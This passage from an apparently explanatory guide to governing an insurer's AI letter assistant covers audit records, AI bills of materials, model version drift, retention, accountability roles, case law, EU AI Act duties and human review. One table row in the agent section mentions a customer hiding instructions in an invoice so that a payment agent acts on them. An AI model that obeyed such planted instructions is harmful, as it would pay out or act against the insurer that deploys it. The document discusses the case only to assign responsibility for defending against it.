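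A model's own explanation, if added to the record, is weak evidence of why clause 14 appeared, because a model can write a plausible explanation for almost any sentence. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* also warns that Opus 5 and several newer Claude models may refuse a request to write out their internal reasoning in the answer. They will still give a short explanation if asked.

*AGL-1*, the proposed design for governing AI across a company, lists much more evidence. It covers nearly everything in the table and adds the access decision for each document (allow, deny or redact), the version of every policy rule applied, the history of any saved memory, and signs that a source is out of date. For a serious case, the design combines all of this into an "audit bundle" with the business owner's sign-off. The access decisions are worth copying, since they would show whether the handler was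 entitled to read what the assistant fetched. But for human review, the minimum evidence includes only whether a person approved the output. It omits the handler's edits, which matter at least as much in a dispute over wording.

*AGL-1* is one independent researcher's design, presented as a reference model, not an empirical benchmark. Nobody has shown that firms that keep all this evidence settle complaints faster or make fewer mistakes. The insurer should start with the seven items in the table and add others when a real dispute shows it needs them.

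Darapaneni and colleagues would extend the chain beyond the letter to include its effect on the customer and what the firm later learns from it. The insurer can do this by linking Mr Hale's complaint to the letter's record.

### The AI bill of materials

An AI bill of materials is a structured, machine-readable list of the models, datasets and software that make up an AI system. It covers more than the record of a letter, which names the model but doesn't describe the whole system behind the letter. If researchers report a serious fault in a model, a firm with such lists can find in minutes every tool that uses it.

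In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published the minimum contents for a list describing an AI system, divided into seven groups. One group describes the list itself, including its author and date. The others cover the system as a whole, its models, its datasets, the infrastructure, security measures and performance. The guidance is voluntary and adds to the lists that many firms already keep for ordinary software. The working group tells compilers to write "unknown" for certain details that they can't get.

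The insurer's list for the letter assistant might include these entries.

| Group | Element | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| The list itself | Author and version | The insurer's IT department, version 3 |
| System | Components | One model, an index of policy wordings, the drafting form |
| System | Data flow | Claims system to the insurer's cloud account and back |
| Model | Identifier | anthropic.claude-opus-5 |
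| Model | Hash | Unknown |
| Datasets | Provenance | Common Crawl, GitHub and Hugging Face named; most of the rest unknown |
| Infrastructure | Software | Amazon's hosted model service |
| Security | Controls | Live access check; no connection to email or payments |
| Performance | Availability | Measured monthly |

A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if even one character of the file changes. With an open-weight model, the insurer could use the hash to check that it was running exactly the file the developer released. It can't do this for Opus 5 because it never receives the model file.

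SPDX, CycloneDX and SWID Tags are the three dominant formats for the lists that firms keep for ordinary software, according to *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025). SPDX comes from the Linux Foundation and is an ISO standard, while CycloneDX comes from OWASP, a software security group, and is a standard of the industry body Ecma. Both are widely used and have similar core features, so the insurer should choose whichever one its existing security software reads. Both were designed for ordinary software, and people are still adding what AI needs. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026), for example, presents a schema that includes the model's hash and the conditions of access to its training data. The schema extends CycloneDX with custom fields, which another firm's software may well ignore.

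A list can also be valid but incomplete. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used an OWASP tool to generate lists for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. All the lists had the required fields, but their completeness scores averaged 54 out of 100, and the highest was 68.7. About 39% named a dataset. Nearly all had a description, but only 211 descriptions (0.2%) contained more than filler.

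Some of the gaps probably come from the tool. None of the 97,940 lists had an entry for intended use, although model publishers often describe it, which suggests that the tool missed it. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that how the tool extracts data may affect which fields appear. Either way, the insurer should read the entries before it accepts a vendor's list.

Even a complete list describes only the system, so it can't show which passages the assistant read on 14 April or what the handler changed in the letter. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (2026) describes a separate proposal for tracing individual decisions, the "decision bill of materials", which isn't yet a formal standard. For now, the insurer can put the list's version number in each letter's record.

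### When the model changes behind its name

Recording a model's name is useful only if the name keeps referring to the same model. OpenAI's *Changelog* shows that the name "chat-latest" changes meaning by design. Since May 2026 it has referred to whichever model ChatGPT currently uses, and OpenAI updated it in June, August and October. OpenAI recommends other models for business software. A firm that used "chat-latest" anyway and logged only that name couldn't tell which model had written a given letter, except by comparing the letter's date with the dates of the updates.

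A fixed name doesn't rule out changes either. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug that had made both models worse at understanding images, but kept their names the same. It announced the fix and advised customers who send images to rerun their tests. That advice would apply to an insurer whose assistant reads surveyors' photographs.

Other providers may not announce their changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 model services from ten providers over more than four months. Each check requested a single token and recorded the probabilities the model gave to its options, which tend to shift when anything about the model changes. The researchers found 37 suspected changes on 29 of the services. When they asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, two replied that they couldn't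 share details.

All but three of the suspected changes affected open-weight models. A company that hosts an open-weight model can alter it, for example by storing its parameters less precisely to save money. *AgentProv* (2026) cites earlier tests in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models gave answers that differed measurably from the reference version's. An insurer that rents an open-weight model from a host therefore can't assume it gets the published version. The hourly check costs only about 14 cents a year for each service, but it needs the model's probabilities, which OpenAI doesn't provide for GPT-6 Astra.

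A request can also go to a different model from the one the software asked for. The newer Claude models have safety filters that sometimes decline harmless requests, and a customer can arrange for a second model to answer instead. A letter about a hacked alarm system, for example, might trigger a filter. Anthropic's response names the model that produced the answer, so the insurer should log that name rather than the one in its request.

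If the filter interrupts an answer that is arriving piece by piece, the second model continues from the text so far, and the letter then contains text from both models. After a switch, Anthropic may send later requests in the same conversation straight to the second model for about an hour, without the usual marker for a switch. Those responses still include the model's name, but software that looks only for the marker would record the wrong model.

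### Pinning a version, and testing it

Firms usually guard against this by version pinning, which means requesting one exact version of a model instead of the latest. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the name "claude-opus-5" always refers to the same trained parameters, though it contains no date. For some earlier models, an undated name pointed to the most recent dated version. The insurer's developers therefore have to know which kind of name they are using.

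Pinning fixes the model's parameters, but Anthropic can still change the software that routes requests, the safety filters and the method for selecting each word. It says such updates occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. The insurer therefore also needs regression tests, which rerun a fixed set of old cases to check whether the results have got worse. It could run its fifty old claims every week and whenever it changes the instructions, the index or the model. Software can check whether each draft has the right amount, clause and complaint deadline.

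Fifty cases will catch a large problem but can easily miss a small one. If an update introduces an error into 2% of letters, the chance that none of the fifty test letters contains it is 0.98^50, or about 36%. A department sending 1,200 letters a day would then send 24 bad ones daily despite passing the test. With 150 test letters, the chance of missing the error falls to about 5%. At Fable 5's launch prices, 150 drafts would cost about $13, so the main expense is finding 150 old claims with known right answers. The tests can still only catch errors in the kinds of claim they include.

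Tests and prompts stored with a vendor can disappear. OpenAI gave customers about six months' notice that it would shut down its store of reusable prompts and its testing service on 30 November 2026. A customer that had kept its prompts only in that store could have lost the old versions.

Providers eventually retire even pinned models. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, but preview versions may get only about two weeks. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. It retired Claude Opus 4.1 exactly a year after the date in the model's name, and requests to that model now fail. Anthropic could retire Opus 5 as early as 24 July 2027 on the platforms it runs, while Amazon sets its own dates. By the time Mr Hale complains in December, the model that drafted his letter may no longer be available.

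### Why running the prompt again may not help

Even if Opus 5 is still available, the same prompt may produce a different letter. A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and the software usually picks among the likely ones partly at random. Programmers could once reduce this randomness by setting a value called the temperature to zero, which made the software always pick the most likely token. Anthropic's latest programming interface no longer accepts this setting, and neither does GPT-6 Astra.

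Setting a model's temperature to zero doesn't guarantee identical answers. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total. If a machine keeps only three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 + 4 comes to 1,000 when it adds from left to right, because it rounds 1,004 down each time. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008 and rounds that up to 1,010. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the provider processes many customers' prompts together, and that the size of the group can change the order of the sums. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference in the totals can decide which one the model picks, and everything after that point may differ.

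*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites experiments in which repeated runs at temperature zero changed a model's accuracy on the same tasks by ten percentage points or more. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) argues that exact repetition is a solvable engineering problem, though solving it slows the model somewhat. A firm running an open-weight model on its own machines could accept the slower speed, but this would be hard to justify for letters.

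The insurer has to keep the original draft because it may never be able to reproduce it. Rerunning the prompt is still useful for finding a cause. If twenty new drafts all cite clause 14, and the citation disappears when someone replaces one document, that document is very probably the source.

### Content credentials

Unlike the insurer's records, which have so far stayed in its own systems, content credentials travel with a file. They follow a standard from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Software that creates or edits an image adds an entry about what it did, including whether it used AI, and signs the record with a digital key. The signature covers a hash of the image, so anyone can later check whether the image has changed.

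People often lose these credentials by accident. A screenshot copies the picture without the credential, many websites and messaging apps remove it when they compress an upload, and older editing software may drop it when saving the file. A missing credential is therefore almost no evidence of where an image came from. A valid one shows who signed the record and that nobody has altered the file since, but someone could still present a genuine photograph of another person's flooded kitchen as a picture of their own.

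The insurer's marketing team should turn credentials on in its image generator and keep the original files. The claims department can treat a valid credential on a customer's photograph as mildly reassuring, but it shouldn't count a missing one against the customer. For letters, the insurer can store a hash of each PDF it sends. It can then check whether a file Mr Hale forwards is the same one, but if he sends a photograph of a printout, someone will have to compare the words.

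### What the records cost

Storage is the smallest cost. A prompt and draft totaling 6,500 tokens take up about 26 kilobytes, so 300,000 letters a year would need about 8 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick.

The more serious drawback is that the insurer creates another store of confidential data, which carries the same duties as a month of prompts kept in its own cloud account. A thief who got into a log of full prompts could read claim notes from the whole department. If the log records who typed each prompt, the insurer could also use it to monitor staff.

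The insurer can avoid much of this by storing references instead of copies. Each letter's record would list the passages and their versions, and the passages themselves would stay in the claim file and the archive of policy wordings. The record would also include a hash of the complete prompt, so that in a dispute someone could reassemble the prompt from its parts and check that the hash matches. This works only if the insurer keeps old versions of everything the record refers to. If Mr Hale has had a note deleted in the meantime, the insurer can't rebuild any prompt that contained it, which seems an acceptable loss.

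Records can also hurt the insurer in court. A judge may order it to hand them over, although the rules differ a good deal between countries. A rejected draft that called Mr Hale dishonest would look terrible, even though nobody sent it. Some lawyers will therefore want to keep as little as possible, but an insurer with no records can't show that it treated him properly, and deleting them after a dispute has begun can be much worse than having kept them. It makes more sense to decide in advance how long to keep records, delete them on schedule, and stop deleting as soon as a complaint arrives.

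If customers in the insurer's country have five years to sue, and the insurer keeps claim files for six years after a claim closes, it could set these periods.

| Record | Kept for |
|---|---|
| The sent letter and its record, including the original draft and the edits | As long as the claim file |
| Old policy wordings, system instructions, bills of materials and test results | Until the last letter that relied on them is gone |
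| Full prompts and rejected drafts | 30 days, for finding faults |
| Access decisions, including refusals | One year |
| Anything connected with an open dispute | Until the dispute ends |

The EU's AI Act will require firms that use high-risk systems to keep the systems' automatic logs for at least six months. The letter assistant probably isn't high-risk, but even if it were, a firm that deleted all its records after six months would have none when Mr Hale complained at eight months.

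### Mr Hale's letter

In December 2027, the complaints team opens the record of his letter.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | anthropic.claude-opus-5 in the response; no second model |
| System instructions | Version 14, unchanged since 2 March |
| Request | "Pay for the floor. Not the boiler, it failed from wear." |
| Sources | Surveyor's report, version 1; policy wording, 2027 edition, clauses 6 and 14 |
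| Tool actions | Checked that the claim was in her queue; saved one draft |
| Edits | Softened the opening; left clause 14 as it was |
| Approval | The handler, by name, 14 April, 16:08 |

Clause 14 of the 2027 edition excludes boilers more than ten years old. The insurer moved most of its customers to that edition in January, but Mr Hale bought a three-year policy in 2025 and is still on the old wording, which has no such clause. The assistant quoted a real clause from the wrong edition because the insurer had put only current wordings in the index. A check for out-of-date sources, of the kind *AGL-1* proposes, would have passed the answer, because the 2027 edition was the newest. The fifty test claims didn't catch the error because none involved a three-year policy.

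The handler's own reason was that the boiler had worn out, and the 2025 wording excludes wear, so the refusal may be right even though the letter explained it wrongly. We can't tell from the record whether the boiler wore out, so someone has to reread the surveyor's report and send Mr Hale a proper answer.

The insurer then adds the old wordings to the index and makes the assistant choose the edition from the policy's start date. Because every record includes the edition, the insurer can search for other letters with the same fault. It finds 90 letters to customers with three-year policies, 12 of which refused something under a clause that isn't in those customers' policies. Nothing in the old wording supports the refusal in two of the 12, so the insurer pays in those cases.

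## Naming who answers for each use

The handler didn't choose the policy wordings in the index, though she looks to blame for clause 14 because the record of Mr Hale's letter shows her name next to "Approval". The product team issued the 2027 edition, the IT department loaded the files it received, and the claims department assumed that the index held everything its handlers needed. Each did its own job properly, but nobody was responsible for making sure that the assistant could read a three-year customer's policy.

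### Four kinds of responsibility

"Responsible" can mean four things here: doing the work, approving it, answering for it inside the firm, or being liable in law. The handler did the work when she asked for the draft and corrected it. She also approved the letter, and the insurer's committee had approved the assistant months earlier. Answering for a use means explaining what went wrong, putting it right and accepting the consequences. This is the job of the accountable owner, a named person who can also stop the use. For the letter assistant, the owner is the head of claims. Legal liability is a duty to pay compensation or a fine. Here it falls on the insurer, which owes Mr Hale whatever he is entitled to under his policy.

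Firms get into trouble when they don't separate approving a use, answering for it and being legally liable for it. If all nine members of a committee that approves an AI assistant also answer for it, each can blame the other eight. An employee who thinks she is legally liable for a letter she sends may hide a mistake instead of reporting it. In most European countries, the employer has to compensate customers for mistakes that staff make in their ordinary work, though it may discipline the employee.

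### The table for the letter assistant

| Task | Does the work | Approves it | Answers for it inside the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding what the assistant is for | Claims managers | The committee, because the use is high-tier | Head of claims |
| Assessing the effects on customers' privacy | A claims manager, advised by the data protection officer | Head of claims | Head of claims |
| Agreeing the vendor's contract | Legal department | Finance director | Head of legal |
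| Choosing which policy wordings go in the index | A wordings specialist in claims | Head of claims | Head of claims |
| Loading the index and setting access rights | IT | Head of IT | Head of IT |
| Running the product and announcing changes | Vendor | Head of IT accepts each change | Head of IT |
| Deciding a claim and checking the letter against its file | Handler | Handler, or her team leader for large claims | Handler |
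| Dealing with errors that a handler can't reasonably spot | Claims and IT | Head of claims | Head of claims |
| Stopping the assistant | IT, at any hour | Head of claims or her deputy | Head of claims |

The fourth row was missing when the assistant quoted clause 14 to Mr Hale. The last column has only one job title in each row, and the register should give that person's name so that a particular person, rather than a department, can be asked to explain the use at a meeting.

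The data protection officer only advises, because the GDPR requires firms to keep this officer free of conflicts of interest, and she couldn't credibly check a decision she had made herself. The vendor isn't in the last column either, because it owes the insurer only what the contract promises. Someone inside the firm therefore has to answer for choosing the vendor and for noticing when its product changes. This matters to many insurers, since EIOPA (2026) found that they rely heavily on ready-made products and models trained by others.

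### Whether the person who clicks "send" is responsible

Many firms tell staff that whoever sends an AI draft is responsible for it. The rule is easy to remember and sensible. A claims handler, for example, knows the claim and is the last person who can stop a bad letter. If she thought she wouldn't be blamed, she might stop reading the drafts.

The rule works well for some errors. The handler should have noticed, for example, if the draft had promised Mr Hale €4,000 when she had agreed €2,400. The clause 14 error was harder to notice because the clause was real and matched the text the assistant had retrieved. To find the error, she would have had to compare the draft with Mr Hale's 2025 policy, although the insurer had bought the assistant partly to save her from looking up clauses. If one handler had sent all 12 of the other refusals with the same fault, it would make sense to ask about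 her work, but if nine handlers had sent them, the cause would almost certainly be something they shared.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes an unfair version of this rule, in which a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of the paper's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water in a crucial tank, so the operators judged it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. They shut off pumps that they should have left running. Newspapers blamed human error, although managers had ignored a recurring fault in the pipes and the designers had left out the gauge.

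Elish studied how the public assigns blame, not legal liability, and chose a few famous accidents. In her counterexample, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, and most of the blame went to its manufacturer. The technicians had no way to see that anything was wrong, and investigators had months to find the software error before the story became public. An operator seems more likely to take the blame when she could see some sign of trouble and people want an explanation quickly. A handler whose name is on a bad letter is in much the same position. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a nurse has to check a medical chatbot and takes the blame for missing its bad advice.

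Experiments suggest that people do shift responsibility in this way. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) asked roughly 1,800 people in four studies to imagine that a two-member team at a bank had made a harmful mistake with loans. The story didn't show which member had caused it. On a 100-point scale, participants gave a human team member 7 to 14 points more responsibility when the other member was an AI than when it was a person (in one comparison, an average of 65.6 versus 51.4). The effect appeared even when participants imagined themselves as the human member.

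Nyilasy and colleagues attribute this to perceived autonomy, meaning that people think an AI has less freedom to choose what it does and so expect more of the human. The studies used imagined cases, and the researchers hadn't registered their plans in advance. Some of the shift is reasonable because software can't answer for anything, but the responsibility could just as well go to whoever chose the AI and set it up.

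Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) did register their plan for *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two cases each, dividing the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. About 36% of them put some blame on the AI. The researchers then explained that an AI can't bear legal fault and asked everyone to divide it again. In 27% to 73% of the judgments that had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers calculated it, some of that blame moved to the victim or the user. That range is too wide to give a useful rate, and real jurors hear evidence and discuss it. Even so, blame taken off the software won't necessarily move to the firm, and some may move to the handler, or to Mr Hale for not reading his policy.

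Someone should still check. Without a handler's check, the €4,000 letter would have gone out too. *The Illusion of Friendship* (2026) argues that a person must be involved whenever generative AI influences an important decision, and that outcomes should be traceable to identifiable people. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) helps reconcile the two positions by arguing that the people who bear responsibility need both room for judgement and something to lose, whereas a person in a crumple zone has only something to lose.

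For the insurer, this means the handler answers for an error if she could have spotted it with the information on her screen and the time she had, and could have held the letter back without getting into trouble. Otherwise the head of claims answers for it, which is why the table has separate rows for the two kinds of error.

### What an accountable owner needs

The head of claims can also end up taking the blame for failures she had little control over, if the insurer puts her name in the register and changes nothing else. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that firms often point to an organisation chart as proof of human oversight, which isn't enough.

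She needs the authority to stop the assistant without asking anyone, to change its instructions, and to refuse a vendor's update until her staff have tested it. She also needs a budget for repairs. The insurer can test this authority by asking her to switch the assistant off at a quiet time. If IT says it needs a director's signature, she isn't really the owner. The risk department should also be able to stop the assistant, because she has a reason to leave a faulty one running if her bonus depends on clearing letters quickly.

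The time she needs is easy to underestimate. If she reads 25 letters a week at four minutes each and spends another hour on complaints, test results and proposed changes, she needs 2 hours 40 minutes a week. If she owned six such uses, she would need 16 hours, so she should pass some of them to her managers, along with the authority to stop those uses. The handlers also need 2 hours 40 minutes a day to check 40 letters at four minutes each. If a productivity target leaves them one hour, they have 90 seconds per letter. Whoever sets that target limits how carefully they can read and should answer for it.

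She needs the register entry, the latest test results, complaints about letters, and notice of any change to the model or the index. She also needs to know how often handlers rewrite a draft completely. The product team has to tell her when it issues a new policy edition. Doing so would probably have prevented the trouble with clause 14.

### Officers, committees, owners and three lines

Firms arrange these roles in several ways, and many firms combine them.

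| Structure | Main advantage | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|
| A single AI officer | Staff know whom to ask, and the rules are consistent | She answers for work she doesn't run, and managers stop thinking about it |
| A cross-functional committee | Legal, security and data problems come up in one meeting | It is slow, and no single member answers for the result |
| An owner in each business unit | The owner knows the work and can change it | Each unit sets its own standard and judges its own results |
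| Three lines | The people who check a use don't depend on its success | It takes more staff, and managers may leave risks to the second line |

In the three-lines model, the claims department, as the first line, runs the assistant and manages its risks day to day. Risk and compliance staff, the second line, set limits and challenge the department's decisions. Internal audit, the third line, later checks whether the first two did what they said they would and reports to the board.

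An EU insurer already has most of this, because Solvency II requires it to have risk management, compliance, internal audit and actuarial functions. In August 2025, EIOPA (2025) published an opinion for national supervisors on how existing insurance law applies to AI. According to DLA Piper (2025), the opinion emphasises clearly defined roles but doesn't impose a single governance model. The opinion makes the insurer's management body accountable and gives the actuarial function a part in overseeing AI within its remit. The European actuaries' association, AAE (2025), welcomed both provisions. Actuaries would be much more involved with an AI tool that estimates future claims than with a letter to Mr Hale.

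There is little evidence on which structures firms use. In July 2024, McKinsey surveyed 1,491 people in 101 countries. Among those whose organisations used AI, 28% said the chief executive oversaw its governance and 17% said the board did. On average, they named two leaders. These figures are more than two years old, and one employee's answer may not match their colleagues' answers. Sharing the job may be sensible, or it may mean that each leader expects the other to do it.

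Evidence on how boards oversee AI is mostly opinion, with little measurement. Corporate Board Member's *As Gen AI Enters The Boardroom, Five Director Must-Dos For 2026* describes a consultancy's conversations with more than 1,600 chief executives, directors and senior leaders. Directors repeatedly asked who was responsible for overseeing AI, and wanted clear routes for reporting problems and a way to switch systems off. The article doesn't report how many raised these points, and the consultancy sells AI governance training to boards. Academic work doesn't supply the missing measurements. Jarzębowicz, Przybyłek and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Generative AI in Information Systems*, reviewed 28 literature reviews and research agendas and placed accountability in a "governance vacuum".

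Without good comparisons, the insurer has to rely on reasoning to choose. Owners in the business units make the most sense as a base, because only the claims department can change how handlers work. The committee should review only high-tier uses, or it may end up with a queue like FinCo's. One person in the risk department can keep the register, chase overdue reviews and take questions from staff without being accountable for every use. Internal audit can examine two or three uses a year.

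Once a quarter, the board should get a page listing the high-tier uses and their owners, any serious errors, overdue reviews, and every use that somebody stopped. Directors don't need to understand technical details such as embeddings. If nobody has stopped a use in two years, a director should ask whether anyone is able to stop one.

### What courts have decided

The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled, but it linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights and applied within days, but didn't get the discount.

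Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also saw no reason why customers should check one part of the site against another. Moffatt received C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

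The decision doesn't bind other courts, and Air Canada defended itself badly. It relied on its contract terms without producing them and gave no information about how the chatbot worked. A better-prepared company might have had a stronger case on the facts, but the argument that its software was a separate entity would probably still have failed. The decision's reasoning would apply even more clearly to Mr Hale's letter, because a person at the insurer read and sent it.

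Later cases have dealt with the other parties in the table. In July 2024, a US federal judge let a job applicant's discrimination claim go ahead against Workday, whose software screens candidates for employers. The judge accepted that a vendor could count as an employer's agent if the employer had delegated part of its hiring to the vendor, but did not decide whether Workday had discriminated. The ruling suggests that a vendor whose product effectively makes the decisions faces more legal risk than one whose product only drafts letters.

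In June 2025, the High Court in London referred lawyers who had cited nonexistent cases to their regulators. It held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results. It also said that managing partners and heads of chambers had to take practical steps to prevent such errors, and that in future the court would ask whether they had. A lawyer can therefore have to answer for not checking a document, and the person who runs the office for not taking steps to prevent the error.

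When several companies are at fault, the law also has to decide how much each one pays. Nguyen and colleagues explain that a 2026 Colorado law divides liability between developers and deployers by their share of fault in certain discrimination cases. Other US rules make each company liable for the full amount. Suppose a customer loses $100,000, and a court finds the developer 80% at fault and the deployer 20%. If each pays only its share, the deployer owes $20,000. Under joint and several liability, the customer can collect the full $100,000 from the deployer, which then has to pursue the developer for the other $80,000. Nguyen and colleagues suggest joint and several liability for anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care, because it protects victims when jurors shift blame to a user with no money. But the rule would be hard on a small firm that made a small mistake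 with a large company's model.

New EU product liability rules cover software and apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. A person injured by a defective product won't have to prove that its maker was careless. The rules cover injury, damaged property and lost data but not purely financial losses, so they wouldn't help a customer whose claim the insurer wrongly refused. The customer would rely on the insurance contract, and the insurer would have to recover what it could from the vendor.

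### What EU law requires of a deployer in December 2026

The duty to train staff already applies to the letter assistant. Article 4 of the AI Act originally required firms to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff knew enough about AI. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced this in July with a duty to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy". Firms must consider what their staff already know, how they will use the system, and whom it will affect, but needn't guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The legislators said they relaxed the duty because it didn't suit every firm and burdened small ones most.

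The insurer could meet the new duty by giving handlers an hour's training on real drafts that contain errors and recording who attended. A general video about AI sent to all 2,000 staff would be harder to defend, because it wouldn't be tailored to what handlers do or to the people their letters affect.

The heavier duties cover only high-risk systems, and the July amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses without changing them. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer must:

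- follow the provider's instructions, and make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and representative;
- assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support";
- monitor the system, and if it presents a serious risk, suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities;
- keep the logs it controls for at least six months;
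- tell workers before using such a system on them, and tell people when it helps to make decisions about them.

A financial firm meets the general monitoring duty by following the governance rules that already apply to it. Systems in use before the start date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A firm could buy early to qualify, but generative AI products change so often that the exemption might not last.

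The letter assistant probably falls outside these duties because, for insurance, Annex III covers only risk assessment and pricing for individuals' life and health cover. IAPP says that routing insurance claims needs proper legal analysis, and recommends an approved note explaining why each system is or isn't high-risk. The insurer should write one for the assistant. The note need only be a page long, and the insurer should revise it if the assistant starts to influence who gets paid.

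Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act defines a deployer as a person or body using an AI system "under its authority". A handler at work uses the assistant under the insurer's authority, so the insurer is the deployer and has the deployer's duties. It can't pass them to the handler by writing "you are responsible for what you send" in a staff policy.

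### When an agent acts and nobody clicks

Suppose that a year later the insurer lets an agent pay small storm claims by itself, up to €200 each and €2,000 a day. One Saturday the agent treats ten photographs of the same broken fence as ten claims and pays the customer €2,000. No handler saw the payments, so the rule about clicking "send" can't be used to decide who answers for them.

The table still applies. The agent did the work, but the head of claims had approved the payments in advance by agreeing to the €200 limit. Who answers depends on what went wrong.

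| What the insurer finds | Who answers inside the firm |
|---|---|
| The agent stayed within its limits and misjudged the claims | Head of claims, who accepted those limits |
| IT had entered the cap as €20,000, and the agent paid more than anyone had agreed | Head of IT |
| The vendor had changed the model without the promised notice | Head of IT, who then claims against the vendor |
| The customer had hidden instructions in an invoice | Head of claims, for letting the agent act on outsiders' documents |
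| A handler had ignored a clear warning about duplicate claims | Handler, if she had the time and authority to act on it |

*The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) similarly argues that responsibility should rest entirely with the people who configure an agent, and that firms should be strictly liable so that they can't use the agent's apparent reasoning as an excuse. But "the people who configure" needs a careful definition, because the programmer who typed "200" into a settings page may have had no say in the number. If he is blamed for someone else's decision, the insurer has only moved the misplaced blame from the claims department to IT.

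The authority the insurer gives an agent should also depend on how well its owner can follow what it does. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* proposes the general hypothesis that giving AI more authority than a firm's oversight, records and governance can support is dangerous, while giving it much less causes needless friction. The hypothesis comes from 18 interviews about software engineering, and nobody has tested it quantitatively. It fits the storm claims well enough. If the head of claims can review all of Saturday's payments on Monday morning, a €2,000 cap is reasonable. If the cap were €50,000, she would need somebody to monitor payments during the weekend.

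The insurer can probably get the €2,000 back, less whatever the fence was worth. The customer's daughter noticed the extra payments within an hour and rang the emergency line, but the person on duty had no authority to stop the agent. The head of claims was at a wedding and couldn't be reached. Her deputy could have stopped it, but the register listed his name without a telephone number.

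## Checking output before it is used

The handler checked the draft of Mr Hale's letter, softened the opening and left clause 14 unchanged. The insurer could truthfully have told a regulator that a human reviews the assistant's letters.

A requirement for human review is a control only if it specifies what the reviewer must do. When asked to review an AI-drafted claim letter, one claims handler might compare every figure with the claim file, while another glances at the first line and clicks "approve", and both would have met a requirement that says only "a human reviews it".

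### What a review has to specify

For letters that refuse all or part of a claim, the insurer could set these rules.

| Question | The insurer's rule |
|---|---|
| Who checks? | The handler who decided the claim, plus a second handler if the refusal is worth more than €10,000 |
| Against what? | The customer's own policy, the surveyor's report and the recorded decision, all opened from the claims system |
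| For which errors? | A wrong amount, clause or policy edition; a reason the handler didn't give; a fact that isn't in the file; a missing complaint deadline |
| For how long? | About four minutes a letter, with a break after every ten |
| With what power? | She can reject the draft, hold the letter overnight or write it by hand, and none of this counts against her output target |

The rule about sources matters most in Mr Hale's case. The draft matched the text his handler could see because both came from the wrong edition, so a reviewer needs a source that the assistant didn't choose.

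The list of errors would also have helped. The handler had typed that the boiler failed from wear, but clause 14 excludes boilers because of their age. This difference was a subtle clue, since an old boiler and a worn-out boiler sound much the same.

A firm can easily give handlers the formal power to reject a draft, but a handler has a good reason to approve it if rejecting it means writing the letter from scratch and still meeting the same daily target.

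### Evidence that review helps

Some of the best evidence for review comes from medicine. *For the record*, a review of research on software that writes up medical appointments, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. In simulations, clinicians took 4.5 minutes on average to edit a draft note. Omissions were harder to find than mistakes because the reader has to notice something that isn't there, which is why the insurer's list includes the complaint deadline.

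AI can also help reviewers. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for people reviewing debt cases in which the defendant hadn't responded. With the assistant, reviewers were 6% more accurate and spent over 25% less time on each requirement. They made 62% fewer errors about the balance owed and 48% fewer about the debtor's address, both of which a reviewer can check against a document. The time savings weren't statistically significant for two other requirements, whether the debtor had agreed to the debt and who had owned it since.

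Doctors' replies to patients are probably the closest match to the insurer's letters. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. In real-world pilots, clinicians seldom used the drafts and nearly always had to edit them before sending. Time savings were inconsistent. Clinicians therefore don't simply approve the drafts, but these results don't measure what share of the errors they caught.

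### When the AI is wrong

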